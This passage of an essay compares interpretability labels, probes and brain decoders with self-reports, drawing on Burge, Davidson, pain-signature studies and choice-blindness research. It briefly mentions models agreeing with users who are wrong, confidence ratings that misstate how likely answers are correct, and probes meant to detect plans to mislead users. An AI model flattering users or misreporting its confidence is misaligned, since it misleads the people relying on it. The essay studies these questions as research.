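Better labelling does not remove the differences between a feature's input and output labels. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that proposes, tests and revises both labels. On the paper's own measure of output labels, the agent scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for TokenChange. Yet the two labels were not equivalent for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. One feature, for example, is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". For such cases, the paper proposes a third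 label that describes how the input and output are connected.

A system that predicts the next word should have many features like this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes a feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up high, the model repeated the word "school". The trigger label names the word the model has just read, and the effect label names a word likely to follow. The war feature could work the same way. If so, its content might be something like "the word 'war' fits here", and both labels would be partial evidence of that content. This seems less plausible for the 13% of pairs with no clear relation, where a theory that ties content to triggers and one that ties it to effects may imply different contents.

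### Different texts, different labels

A trigger label also depends on which texts the labeller used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 paper, describes how a neuron in an early language model could seem to represent one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons. This happens partly because common text datasets contain only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so a labeller may see a simple pattern that would not hold in a wider sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that different datasets can lead to inconsistent labels for the same feature.

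Sparse autoencoder features are cleaner units than neurons, but they are still hard to label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's strongest examples were too narrow, while labels based on its whole range of activity could be too broad to mean much. Some features look "dead" because nothing in the sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2 and used the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses to guess what might activate it. This worked for 62% of the features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and for 9% of those from the MLP layers. A single token was usually enough to activate the feature.

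OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they were "simply describing a correlation". *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from models that process images. The images that most activated one feature showed birds in trees, and the feature's label was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." When the researchers gave the model a blank white image and amplified the feature, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The feature was apparently about the branches, so the label would fail on a tree without a bird.

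The researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. When the labelling model was given whole images with the active regions highlighted, it described background features as animals in 125 cases. When it was given only the active regions, this fell to 23 cases for one of the models, Gemma 3. Steering produced no such errors. The researchers chose these 300 features because their scores disagreed, so the figures don't show how common the mistake is overall, and steering alone did worse than the usual method on most other measures. Steering is still a useful partial answer to the disjunction problem. Birds and branches appear together in the photographs, so adding more photographs like them could not separate the two, but an intervention can.

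New data can also change a feature's effects while its triggers stay the same. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Some features were active for particular names. When Munigety reworded the prompts, these features could stay active in the same pattern while their effects on the answer weakened substantially. Checking only their triggers would not have revealed any problem with their labels. The features that responded most selectively to one name also tended to have less effect. The study was small, covering fifteen features in one old model.

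### A model that always answers yes

A probe can read information from a model's activations that seems to have no effect on its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a proposed conclusion. The model had to say in one word, yes or no, whether the conclusion followed. It answered yes every time, although half the conclusions had one change, such as an added "not", that made them invalid.

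The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activations for arguments with 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe's AUC was 0.964, which means it scores a random valid argument higher than a random invalid one 96.4% of the time.

Altered conclusions often sound odd by themselves, which explains some of the signal. A probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. The best evidence that the model also checks conclusions against the premises comes from conclusions that swapped who did what while keeping the same words. On these, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

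The researchers also found where the information gets lost. Before it answers, the model gives every possible token a score. Take the margin:

m = score(yes) − score(no)

The model answers yes when the margin, m, is above zero. The margin was usually higher for valid arguments, with an AUC of 0.887, so most of what the probe found had reached the model's output scores. But m was above zero on all 1,200 problems and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above it. When the researchers moved the cut-off from zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by lowering the average margin to about zero. A larger model from the same family, with 4 billion parameters, had little of this bias and got 93% right without either change.

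The model's output scores ranked valid arguments above invalid ones fairly reliably, but they were biased towards "yes". Someone who saw only its answers would have thought it couldn't tell the two apart, while someone who saw only the probe results might have thought it was concealing what it knew. The answers were about arguments, not the model itself, but a model's self-reports pass through the same output scores, so a similar bias could distort them too. Asking the opposite question is an easy way to check for this bias. When the researchers did this, the model still mostly answered "yes", and its accuracy fell to 38%.

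### Does unused information count?

On a purely informational theory, the model's state represented validity whatever the model did with it. Yetman also requires that the system be able to exploit the information and that the state help cause the behaviour. The worked examples are decent evidence that Qwen could exploit the information. It is less certain that the state helped cause the answer, because Villuri and colleagues did not change the state to see whether the answer changed.

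Results are harder to interpret when researchers remove information and the model performs just as well. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). A probe could read how many brackets were open at each point, but removing the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Accuracy fell by about 97 percentage points when the researchers instead stopped the model from attending to the matching opening bracket. These results suggest that the count is a by-product, like the ink in Yetman's map of Toronto, but further experiments suggested that the removed directions help the model work out which bracket to attend to. So even a clean null result may not show that a model ignores the information removed.

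In larger models, the features a probe relies on and the features that affect the model's answer can partly overlap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe in Gemma-2 9B down into sparse autoencoder features. The model was instructed to give wrong answers when judging factual statements. The features most aligned with the probe and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that were important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. A probe labelled "truth" may therefore rely mostly on features that have little to do with how the model decides what to say.

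It seems wrong to count everything a probe can find in a state as part of what the state represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, points out that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, though it can still pass on information from its input. Tree rings similarly carry information about past droughts, but we don't normally say the tree represents them.

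*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Its example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The program may depend on that count even though it matches nothing in the input or the output, so neither a trigger label nor an effect label would describe it well. This view deals reasonably with information the model doesn't use, treating it as evidence about the input but not as part of what the state represents for the model. However, it makes a feature's meaning harder to discover, because a researcher would have to understand the surrounding computation as well as what triggers the feature and what it does.

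A probe that reliably detects plans that would mislead a user could be a good alarm even if the model never uses the information the probe reads, but in that case it would be poor evidence that the model is trying to mislead anyone.

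## Burge's arthritis patient and the words a model uses for its own states

Labels and self-reports both use ordinary words, such as "deceptive" or "uncertain". When the two conflict, one of them may be wrong about the model's internal state, or the labeller and the model may be using a word differently. The comparison therefore depends on what determines the words' meanings. Social externalists hold that speakers don't determine this alone, and Tyler Burge uses the example of a patient with arthritis to argue that the same is true of the contents of thoughts.

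Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) sets out the argument in three steps:

1. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis. He has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and he would rather have it than liver cancer. He also thinks it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this can't be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, accepts the correction, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.
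2. Now imagine the same man with exactly the same life up to the moment he tells the doctor. Every physical event in his body is the same, and so are his pains and all the words he has heard and said. Only the people around him differ. Their doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, which includes the one in his thigh.
3. In the imagined community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis. When the man there says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, and it may well be true.

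The man is internally the same in both cases. Yet in one he falsely believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, and in the other he probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. The difference comes only from how other people use the word "arthritis", whereas on Twin Earth it came from a different liquid.

Philosophers disagree about how far the argument extends. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that it shows all beliefs depend on the believer's community, or that all general terms work like "water". Much seems to depend on the patient's reaction. If he had told the doctor that he would keep using "arthritis" his own way, it would be natural to say that he meant something else by it.

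### Can speakers be wrong about their own words?

If Burge is right, people may often fail to know what they think, because they only partly understand the words they think with. Two essays from the 1980s in Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) defend first-person authority against this worry.

Davidson used himself as an example. He had long believed that only inflammation from calcium deposits counted as arthritis. Suppose he and a friend, Arthur, who knows better, both say that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's account, they express the same belief. But someone relaying their remarks to a doctor diagnosing Carl would need to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson takes this as a sign that the two men's thoughts differ, since the content of one belief depends on the content of others. He admits Burge could answer that the report without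 this detail is true but misleading.

Davidson agrees that meaning depends on things outside the speaker. In his thought experiment, lightning turns a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and seems to write his articles, but Davidson doesn't see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes, because it never learned the words by using them to talk about things. However, he rejects the idea that the community's standard usage decides what a speaker means. In the most basic cases, he thinks, a speaker's words mean whatever regularly causes her to apply them. On this view, she can misapply a word occasionally, but she can't regularly misapply her own words.

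Davidson explains first-person authority by the difference between speaking and interpreting, not by the speaker's looking inward. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and he and his listener both know that he holds the sentence true and that he knows what he meant by it. Davidson then knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because the listener still has to work out what the words mean from clues such as Davidson's background and his other remarks. Davidson can't interpret himself in this way. If someone asks what he meant, he can hardly do better than to say that his sentence is true if and only if Wagner died happy.

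On this account, a model could have authority about its beliefs without access to its own activations. But the account assumes that the speaker holds the sentence true, and with a language model we often want to find out whether it does. The model might write "Wagner died happy" as part of a story or to please a user.

Davidson also limits first-person authority to attitudes such as belief, desire and intention, and allows that speakers can be wrong even about these. A man who says he noticed that the house was on fire has authority over whether he believes it, only partial authority over how the fire caused his belief, and none over whether there is a fire. Applied to a model, this would give more reason to trust its reports of beliefs and goals than its reports of how it reached an answer.

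*Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority* explains how Burge's view can also leave room for first-person authority. When the patient thinks "I believe I have arthritis in my thigh", he describes his belief with the same concept that the belief contains. If his community had given him a different concept, the belief and the description would have changed together. This guarantees that he picks out the right belief, but not that he understands it. Sorgiovanni (2015), an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that on Burge's view a slow move between two settings can still undermine self-knowledge.

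### Does a language model belong to a language community?

The patient's word has its public meaning because he belongs to a community of English speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model could belong to such a community too. They imagine ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student called Luke who texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has made a claim about Peano, which is false because Gödel proved the result.

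The difference is that Luke picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. His knowledge can't explain the difference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. A model trained on that sentence picked up the name from the same people. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's isolation from the world does not by itself stop its words from referring. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary person who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to write messages on a screen. Most people would presumably say that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano.

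They leave open whether models really are members of the community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker may need at least an implicit form of the intention that Kripke required, which small children have and ants lack. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, and that current models can't care about this. He concludes that models can't make assertions, and takes this as a reason to doubt that they know what words mean.

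Burge's patient accepts the doctor's correction. Models often accept correction too, but they may do so even when the user is wrong, which looks more like agreeing with whoever is present than deferring to a linguistic community.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument fits only a narrow class of words. The history of "Peano" leads back to a man, and the history of "water" to a liquid. But the histories of "democracy" and "love" don't begin with an object or event, and words like "here" and "I" depend on who is speaking and where. This matters for self-reports, because "I am confident" contains neither a name nor a kind term. Deference may still help with "confident", because Burge's argument needs only a standard use and a speaker who is held to it, and "confident" has a fairly standard use. It's harder to see how deference could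 settle what "I" refers to.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer an account of meaning that does not require models to belong to any community. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make the copy. A model's words can inherit their reference in a similar way. Its new sentences can inherit meaning too, because the model is sensitive to whether its training text makes sense and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A program that picked words at random could produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" only by a fluke, and the sentence would have no meaning.

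Inheritance doesn't explain new names so easily. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and invent a name for them, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the model can't have inherited that reference from text that already used the name for him. On standard theories, a new name refers to someone only if somebody intends it to. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intention could come from the people who rated the model's answers, built it, prompted it or read its output, and find problems with each. They suggest that the model itself may have intended the name to refer to Robespierre. This fits interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains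 its behaviour well.

The word "I" is more like a new name than like "Shakespeare". If someone photocopies a diary page that says "I am tired", the copy is about the diarist, not the person who copied it. So inheriting the word "I" from earlier speakers can't by itself make a model's "I am confident" about the model. But users take the sentence to be about the model, and developers train chatbots to use "I" for themselves, which may be enough.

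But Baggio and Murphy suggest that the characters a model simulates might belong to our community, rather than the model itself. In that case, "I am confident" could be true of the character but reveal little about the network's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for discounting self-reports: the same model can play characters that claim to be conscious and characters that deny it.

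### When a model says "I am confident"

Suppose the answers to these questions show that a model's "I am confident" has its usual public meaning, that the speaker thinks the answer is probably right. We would then know what would make the statement true, but not whether it is true. If Cappelen and Dever are right that meaning comes from outside the machine, we can't learn what "confident" means by examining the network, but doing so may still help us find out whether the model is confident.

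Suppose a model has an internal state that is strong when its text is fluent, meaning that each word follows easily from the last. In its training text, people tended to write "I am confident" after fluent passages, so the model learned to write it whenever this state is strong. On everyday questions, its fluent answers are right 90% of the time and its halting ones 50%. Someone who tested it only on these questions would find its reports useful, and a labeller might well call the state "confidence". Then a user asks questions about medieval land law. The model's training text included plenty of legal prose but few of the relevant facts, so its answers are just as fluent and it writes "I am confident" after nearly all of them, although only 30% are right.

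The errors don't make these reports false, since people can be confident and wrong. A student who is sure of whatever comes easily to mind really is sure. Whether the model's reports are true depends on what else the fluency state does, and there are at least two possibilities:

- The state also makes the model stand by its answers under challenge and skip looking things up. It then does much of the work of confidence, so "I am confident" is roughly true, although the confidence is misplaced.
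- The state affects nothing except the phrase. Something else in the network controls whether the model looks things up, and it is working properly. The model writes "I am confident" and then immediately goes to check, so the report is false.

The model's words, their public meaning and the triggers of the fluency state are the same in both cases. Researchers who steered the model and looked only at its report would not be able to tell the cases apart either, because strengthening the state would produce "I am confident" in both. The report depends on the state, as the report of soccer did, but may still misdescribe that state.

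Researchers can make the public meaning even more definite by defining the words in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models ten defined phrases to choose from, where "Highly likely" means a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 that the answer is correct. The definition doesn't explain what in the model leads it to choose that phrase.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated this with a two-stage test. Models answered questions and rated their confidence, either on a ten-step scale of phrases or as a number. Later they saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the ratings predicted this choice and how well they predicted whether the answer was correct, and took the difference:

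gap = AUC(choice) − AUC(correctness)

For four models on two sets of questions, the gap for the phrases ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. Kumaran also calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, and the median gap for this measure was about 0.02. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with these probabilities, the remainder still predicted the models' choices but predicted correctness at close to chance level. In one model, Gemma 4, steering along a direction for stated confidence changed its later choices.

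These models therefore seem closer to the imaginary one that stands by its answers. Their ratings are decent evidence of what they will do, but weaker evidence that they are right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, across 30 models, stated confidence on individual classification questions was, on average, only weakly associated with confidence calculated from the models' output scores.

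Burge and Davidson give us different ways to describe Kumaran's results. On Burge's view, "highly likely" has its public meaning, so the models often misreport how likely they are to be right. On Davidson's view, a word's meaning depends on what regularly prompts the speaker to use it, so the models' "highly likely" might mean something like "I would stand by this" and be mostly true. Burge's description seems more useful, because users will take the phrase in its ordinary sense. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the question of whether model outputs alter a community's meanings. If they do, and enough people learn the phrase from chatbots, the models' use of it might become correct.

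### Labels depend on public language too

A labeller who examines the network, or text that activates it, still has to describe it in a public language. Suppose a feature is active on passages about inflamed joints and about the patient's kind of thigh pain. The label "arthritis" would be too narrow if the labeller belonged to our community, but could be correct if they belonged to Burge's imagined one.

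The doubts about self-reports also apply to labels written by another model. Anyone who thinks language models' outputs are meaningless has to say the same of the millions of feature labels that models have written, at least until a person reads them. If those labels are meaningful because of how people have used the words in them, the words in a self-report are meaningful for the same reason.

Researchers choose a probe's labels before they train it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello probes that were trained to classify each square as black, white or blank, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time. That accuracy doesn't show that the network itself divides the squares into those three categories.

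Some of a model's concepts may have no good name in any human language. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that a label may identify a machine concept that only partly overlaps with a human one, and recommends inventing new words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried this by training new words into a model, each for a concept such as flattery or incorrect answers, and asking the model what the words meant. It defined the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

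Hewitt and colleagues tested such descriptions by putting them into a prompt and measuring whether they produced the intended behaviour. Some descriptions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to the concept but have a similar effect on the model. A description like this can control a model well and still mislead any person who reads it. A safety researcher needs a description in a language that people share, even if one might say, following Davidson, that the model uses the synonym correctly in a language of its own.

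### Can a sincere report help make itself true?

So far, we have treated reports as descriptions of states that exist whether or not anyone reports them. On constitutive views, being ready to report a state sincerely is part of being in it. For example, part of intending to leave is being ready to say sincerely that you intend to. This would help explain how people know so much about their own minds with so little effort, the puzzle that opens Wright, Smith and Macdonald's *Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000). If readiness to report an intention is part of having it, we should expect people to usually report their intentions correctly.

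Sydney Shoemaker held that if a person sincerely reports a thought, nothing could show that the report is false. Davidson replies that we would first have to know which statements deserve this treatment, and that our only sign is that we already treat them as self-reports.

Richard Rorty imagined that people once judged their own minds from behaviour, just as they judged everyone else's. In his story, they then noticed that they could report their thoughts without observing themselves, and that these reports explained their behaviour better than other people's accounts did. Eventually they made respecting such reports a convention. Davidson objects that this doesn't show that the reports describe the same states as other people's accounts.

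Rorty's story nonetheless suggests a reasonable standard for models, whose reports could earn authority by explaining their behaviour better than outside descriptions do. Some evidence suggests that models fall short of this standard. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Song and colleagues in which models predicted their own judgments about grammar no better than another model with equivalent knowledge predicted them. This counts against privileged access, at least for grammar. It does not refute constitutive views, which don't treat reports as observations.

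A constitutive view would require the model to be sincere and to commit itself by what it says. A person who says she intends to leave gives others a reason to hold her to it, and they can ask her why if she stays. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that research on model introspection has found only causal links and correlations, such as those between internal states and reports, which do not amount to commitment. Kumaran's results come closer, because stated confidence correlated with whether the model later stood by its answer. But in two models, the activation immediately after the answer already predicted that decision. Kumaran does not claim that the ratings caused the decisions, only that both reflected a shared internal state. The readiness to commit therefore seems to have existed whether or not the model reported it.

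The imaginary model that says "I am confident" and then goes to check is a harder case for constitutive views, because the model clearly doesn't become confident by saying so. A defender can reply that a report is only part of what makes a state what it is, and that the rest of the speaker's behaviour has to fit. This is plausible for people, since if a man keeps announcing that he intends to quit smoking but never tries, we eventually stop believing that he intends to.

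To meet the same condition, a model's report of a goal would have to stay consistent when the question was reworded or the model was given a different role. It would also have to fit what the model does later, including when nobody has asked about its goals. A report that met this condition would deserve a lot of weight, even against a well-tested label. But researchers could only check whether a report met it by studying the model's behaviour, so the report couldn't replace outside evidence.

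## Brain scans and reports of pain: the same conflict in people

Doctors usually measure pain by asking patients how much it hurts. They can't do this with patients who are unable to communicate, and insurers and courts sometimes doubt the patients who can, so researchers have tried to measure pain from brain activity. When a brain scan conflicts with a patient's report, the problem is much the same as when an interpretability label conflicts with a language model's report, except that we have far more experience relying on people's reports.

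### How brain decoding works

The method is called brain decoding, and it closely resembles probing a language model. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain it with an imaginary experiment on vision:

1. People lie in a scanner and look at striped patterns, which tilt one way on some trials and another way on others. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve activity. It gives a number for each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across.
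2. The researchers choose a region to study, such as the primary visual cortex. If it contains N voxels, each trial produces a list of N numbers.
3. They train a classifier on some of the trials, telling it which way the stripes tilted each time, so that it finds a boundary between the two kinds of list.
4. They test the classifier on the remaining trials, then repeat the process with different trials held back. If its average accuracy is reliably better than chance, the activity carries information about the tilt.

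The researchers need to know the right answer for every training trial. They know the tilt of the stripes because they chose it. In pain studies, they can choose the temperature of a device on someone's arm, but they have to ask the person how much it hurts.

### A brain signature for pain

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, did this in four studies of 114 healthy people. In the first, 20 people felt warmth or painful heat on the left forearm for ten seconds at a time and rated each experience on a nine-point scale. The researchers then trained a program to predict these ratings from activity in brain regions that they had picked out from earlier studies. The result, called the neurologic pain signature, is a fixed set of weights:

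s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is the activity in one voxel, each w is that voxel's weight, and s is the predicted pain. The researchers trained the program on 19 of the 20 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each person. Its predictions were off by about one point on average and had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ratings.

The signature can also classify each case as painful or painless, by counting any score above a threshold as pain. Its sensitivity is the share of painful cases it classifies correctly, and its specificity is the share of painless cases it classifies correctly. Both were 95% for telling painful heat from warmth in the first study, and 93% in the second, which used 33 new people and a different scanner. In the second study, the scores correlated slightly better with people's ratings (0.73) than with the temperature (0.65), which suggests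 that the signature measured more than temperature.

The third study tested whether the signature could distinguish pain from other unpleasant experiences. Forty people who still felt rejected after a recent breakup looked at photos of their ex-partners. The signature correctly identified physical pain in 85% of them, but also classified the response to the ex-partner as pain in 27%. It was more accurate when comparing two scans from the same person, identifying the one that showed more pain 95% of the time. In the fourth study, an opioid painkiller reduced the signature's response by 53%, whether or not people knew they were receiving it.

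The signature was a little less accurate in later tests. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied it to 18 studies and found a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 92%. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, this signature and a second one together explained only 25.7% of the variation in ratings of individual trials, but 89.4% when the researchers averaged over 25 trials.

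### Less pain, same signature

Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, found a large gap between the signature and the pain people reported. They put the same inactive cream on different patches of skin and told people that the cream on one patch was a painkiller called Prodicaine. To make this convincing, they secretly used less heat on that patch during a practice phase. In the scanner, both patches received the same range of temperatures.

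People still rated the heat on the Prodicaine patch as less painful. Their average rating fell from just above "moderate" to between "weak" and "moderate". The signature barely changed. The table gives the size of each drop in standard deviations, where 0.5 is a medium-sized effect. It also includes an earlier analysis of 20 studies that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues cite.

| Test of placebo | Drop in pain ratings | Drop in signature |
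| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat, 392 people | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Pressure, same people | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Earlier analysis, 603 people | 0.66 | 0.08 |

The signature was not simply too crude to register a difference, because its response rose as the temperature went from 46.5 to 47.5 °C.

People may have felt less pain, in which case the first signature misses part of what they feel. Or they may have felt the same pain but given it a lower number, perhaps because they believed in the cream. The placebo did reduce the second signature, which researchers had trained to predict the differences in ratings that remain after accounting for the heat and the first signature. The placebo also affected activity in regions linked to motivation and value. So the cream seems to have changed more than the number people chose. But the second signature was itself trained on ratings and may partly reflect how people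 decide on a number, so the ratings may still be somewhat biased.

The researchers dealt with the conflict by narrowing the label. Wager and colleagues had described the brain pattern as a signature of physical pain, while Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues treat it as a marker of nociceptive pain. Nociception is the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, which usually leads to pain but is not the same as feeling it. This is a practical case of the disjunction problem, because a pattern that tracks nociception and one that tracks felt pain will make nearly the same predictions as long as differences in heat cause most of the differences in ratings. The cream separated the two, and people's reports showed that the original label was too broad.

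Other measures of pain also disagree. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, from 2024, found that existing signatures could not predict how much pain showed on people's faces, and proposed another signature for that. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates*, a placebo analysis from July 2026, links the first of the two older signatures to pain from different levels of harmful input and the second to changes in reported pain that don't depend on the stimulus.

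### Should a scan overrule a patient?

The main argument against letting a scan overrule a patient starts from the fact that pain is by definition subjective, as Davis (2016) points out in *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain*. A low score on a brain signature of pain shows that someone's brain lacks the pattern that usually accompanies reports of pain in other people. Wager and colleagues accept that a low score could not rule out pain that arises in the brain in some unusual way. They also warn that the signature may be less accurate in patients than in healthy volunteers, and that nobody had validated it for clinical pain.

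Even without this argument, the scan's accuracy is too low. Suppose 100 people claim compensation for pain, and 90 of them are in pain. With a sensitivity of 73%, the scan would miss about 24 of those 90. With a specificity of 92%, it would correctly give a low score to about 9 of the other 10. So about 33 people would get a low score, and nearly three quarters of them would be in pain. This calculation favors the scan, because it assumes that the signature works as well on chronic pain as on pain that researchers cause in a laboratory. In 2017, an expert task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain advised against using brain imaging to support or dispute a person's claim to have chronic pain.

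Zhang, Gewandter and Geha (2022) are more hopeful about the technology. In *Brain Imaging Biomarkers for Chronic Pain*, they argue that chronic pain will soon have objective tests. Research with patients has made some progress. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* reports that pressing on the sore knees of people with osteoarthritis produced a strong signature response, which changed with the painkiller naproxen but not with placebo, even after 120 days. But the researchers chose when to cause the pain, whereas a test for compensation claims would have to detect an ache that comes and goes by itself.

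Scans can still be useful evidence. Wager and colleagues suggest using them to confirm pain in patients who can't communicate. Treating a high score as evidence when there is no report is much easier to justify than using a low score to reject a report.

### Reports calibrate the decoder

If a decoder's labels come from people's reports, its authority seems to depend on those reports. Dream decoding is a clear example. *Reporting dream experience*, a paper on whether to trust dream reports, describes a 2013 experiment in which Horikawa and colleagues collected about 200 reports from three people falling asleep in a scanner. The researchers grouped the words for objects and scenes in these reports into categories and found matching photos on the internet. They showed the photos to the same people while they were awake, and trained a decoder to tell the categories apart. According to a follow-up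 paper, *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding*, the decoder could then predict dreamed objects from brain activity during sleep.

The decoder was trained on photos, so it did not simply learn to match brain activity to dream reports. But its categories came from the reports, which were also the only way to check its predictions. If a sleeper says she dreamed of a street and the decoder predicts "book", nobody can look at the dream to see which is right.

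A report of pain need not always override a brain scan. At first, people could check thermometers only against what felt hot or cold, yet today we trust a thermometer over a feverish person who says the room is freezing. We do so because thermometers agree with one another and with other things we know about heat, such as when water boils. We might come to trust a pain decoder in the same way if several independent measures agreed with it and explained why a report was wrong. At the moment, measures of pain often disagree, and researchers have mostly responded by relabeling the decoder.

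### Four identical pairs of stockings

People are much less reliable when they explain why they did something. The classic evidence is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

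In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were chosen to influence their later answers. For example, learning "ocean-moon" was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled how often students gave the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

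Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about what influenced them by judging what would be a plausible cause. To test this, they had participants read a job application, judge the applicant, and say how each of five facts had affected their judgments. The researchers varied these facts, which included whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then compared the participants' answers with the guesses of other people, who had not read the application, about how such facts would affect their own judgments.

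For judgments of intelligence, the participants' explanations had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, compared with 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. For how much they liked the applicant, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct explanation is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. This is close to a test for privileged access, though a demanding one, because a person could look inward, find the right answer, and still do no better than a good guesser.

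These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have known that position mattered but not said so for fear of looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers expected.

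### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photos of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then used a card trick to hand over the photo the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers also counted what they said in interviews afterwards.

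People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so they couldn't have been describing the original choice. A few instead praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn, apparently remembering the face they had chosen. The effect is called choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found it again with jam and tea in a shop, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

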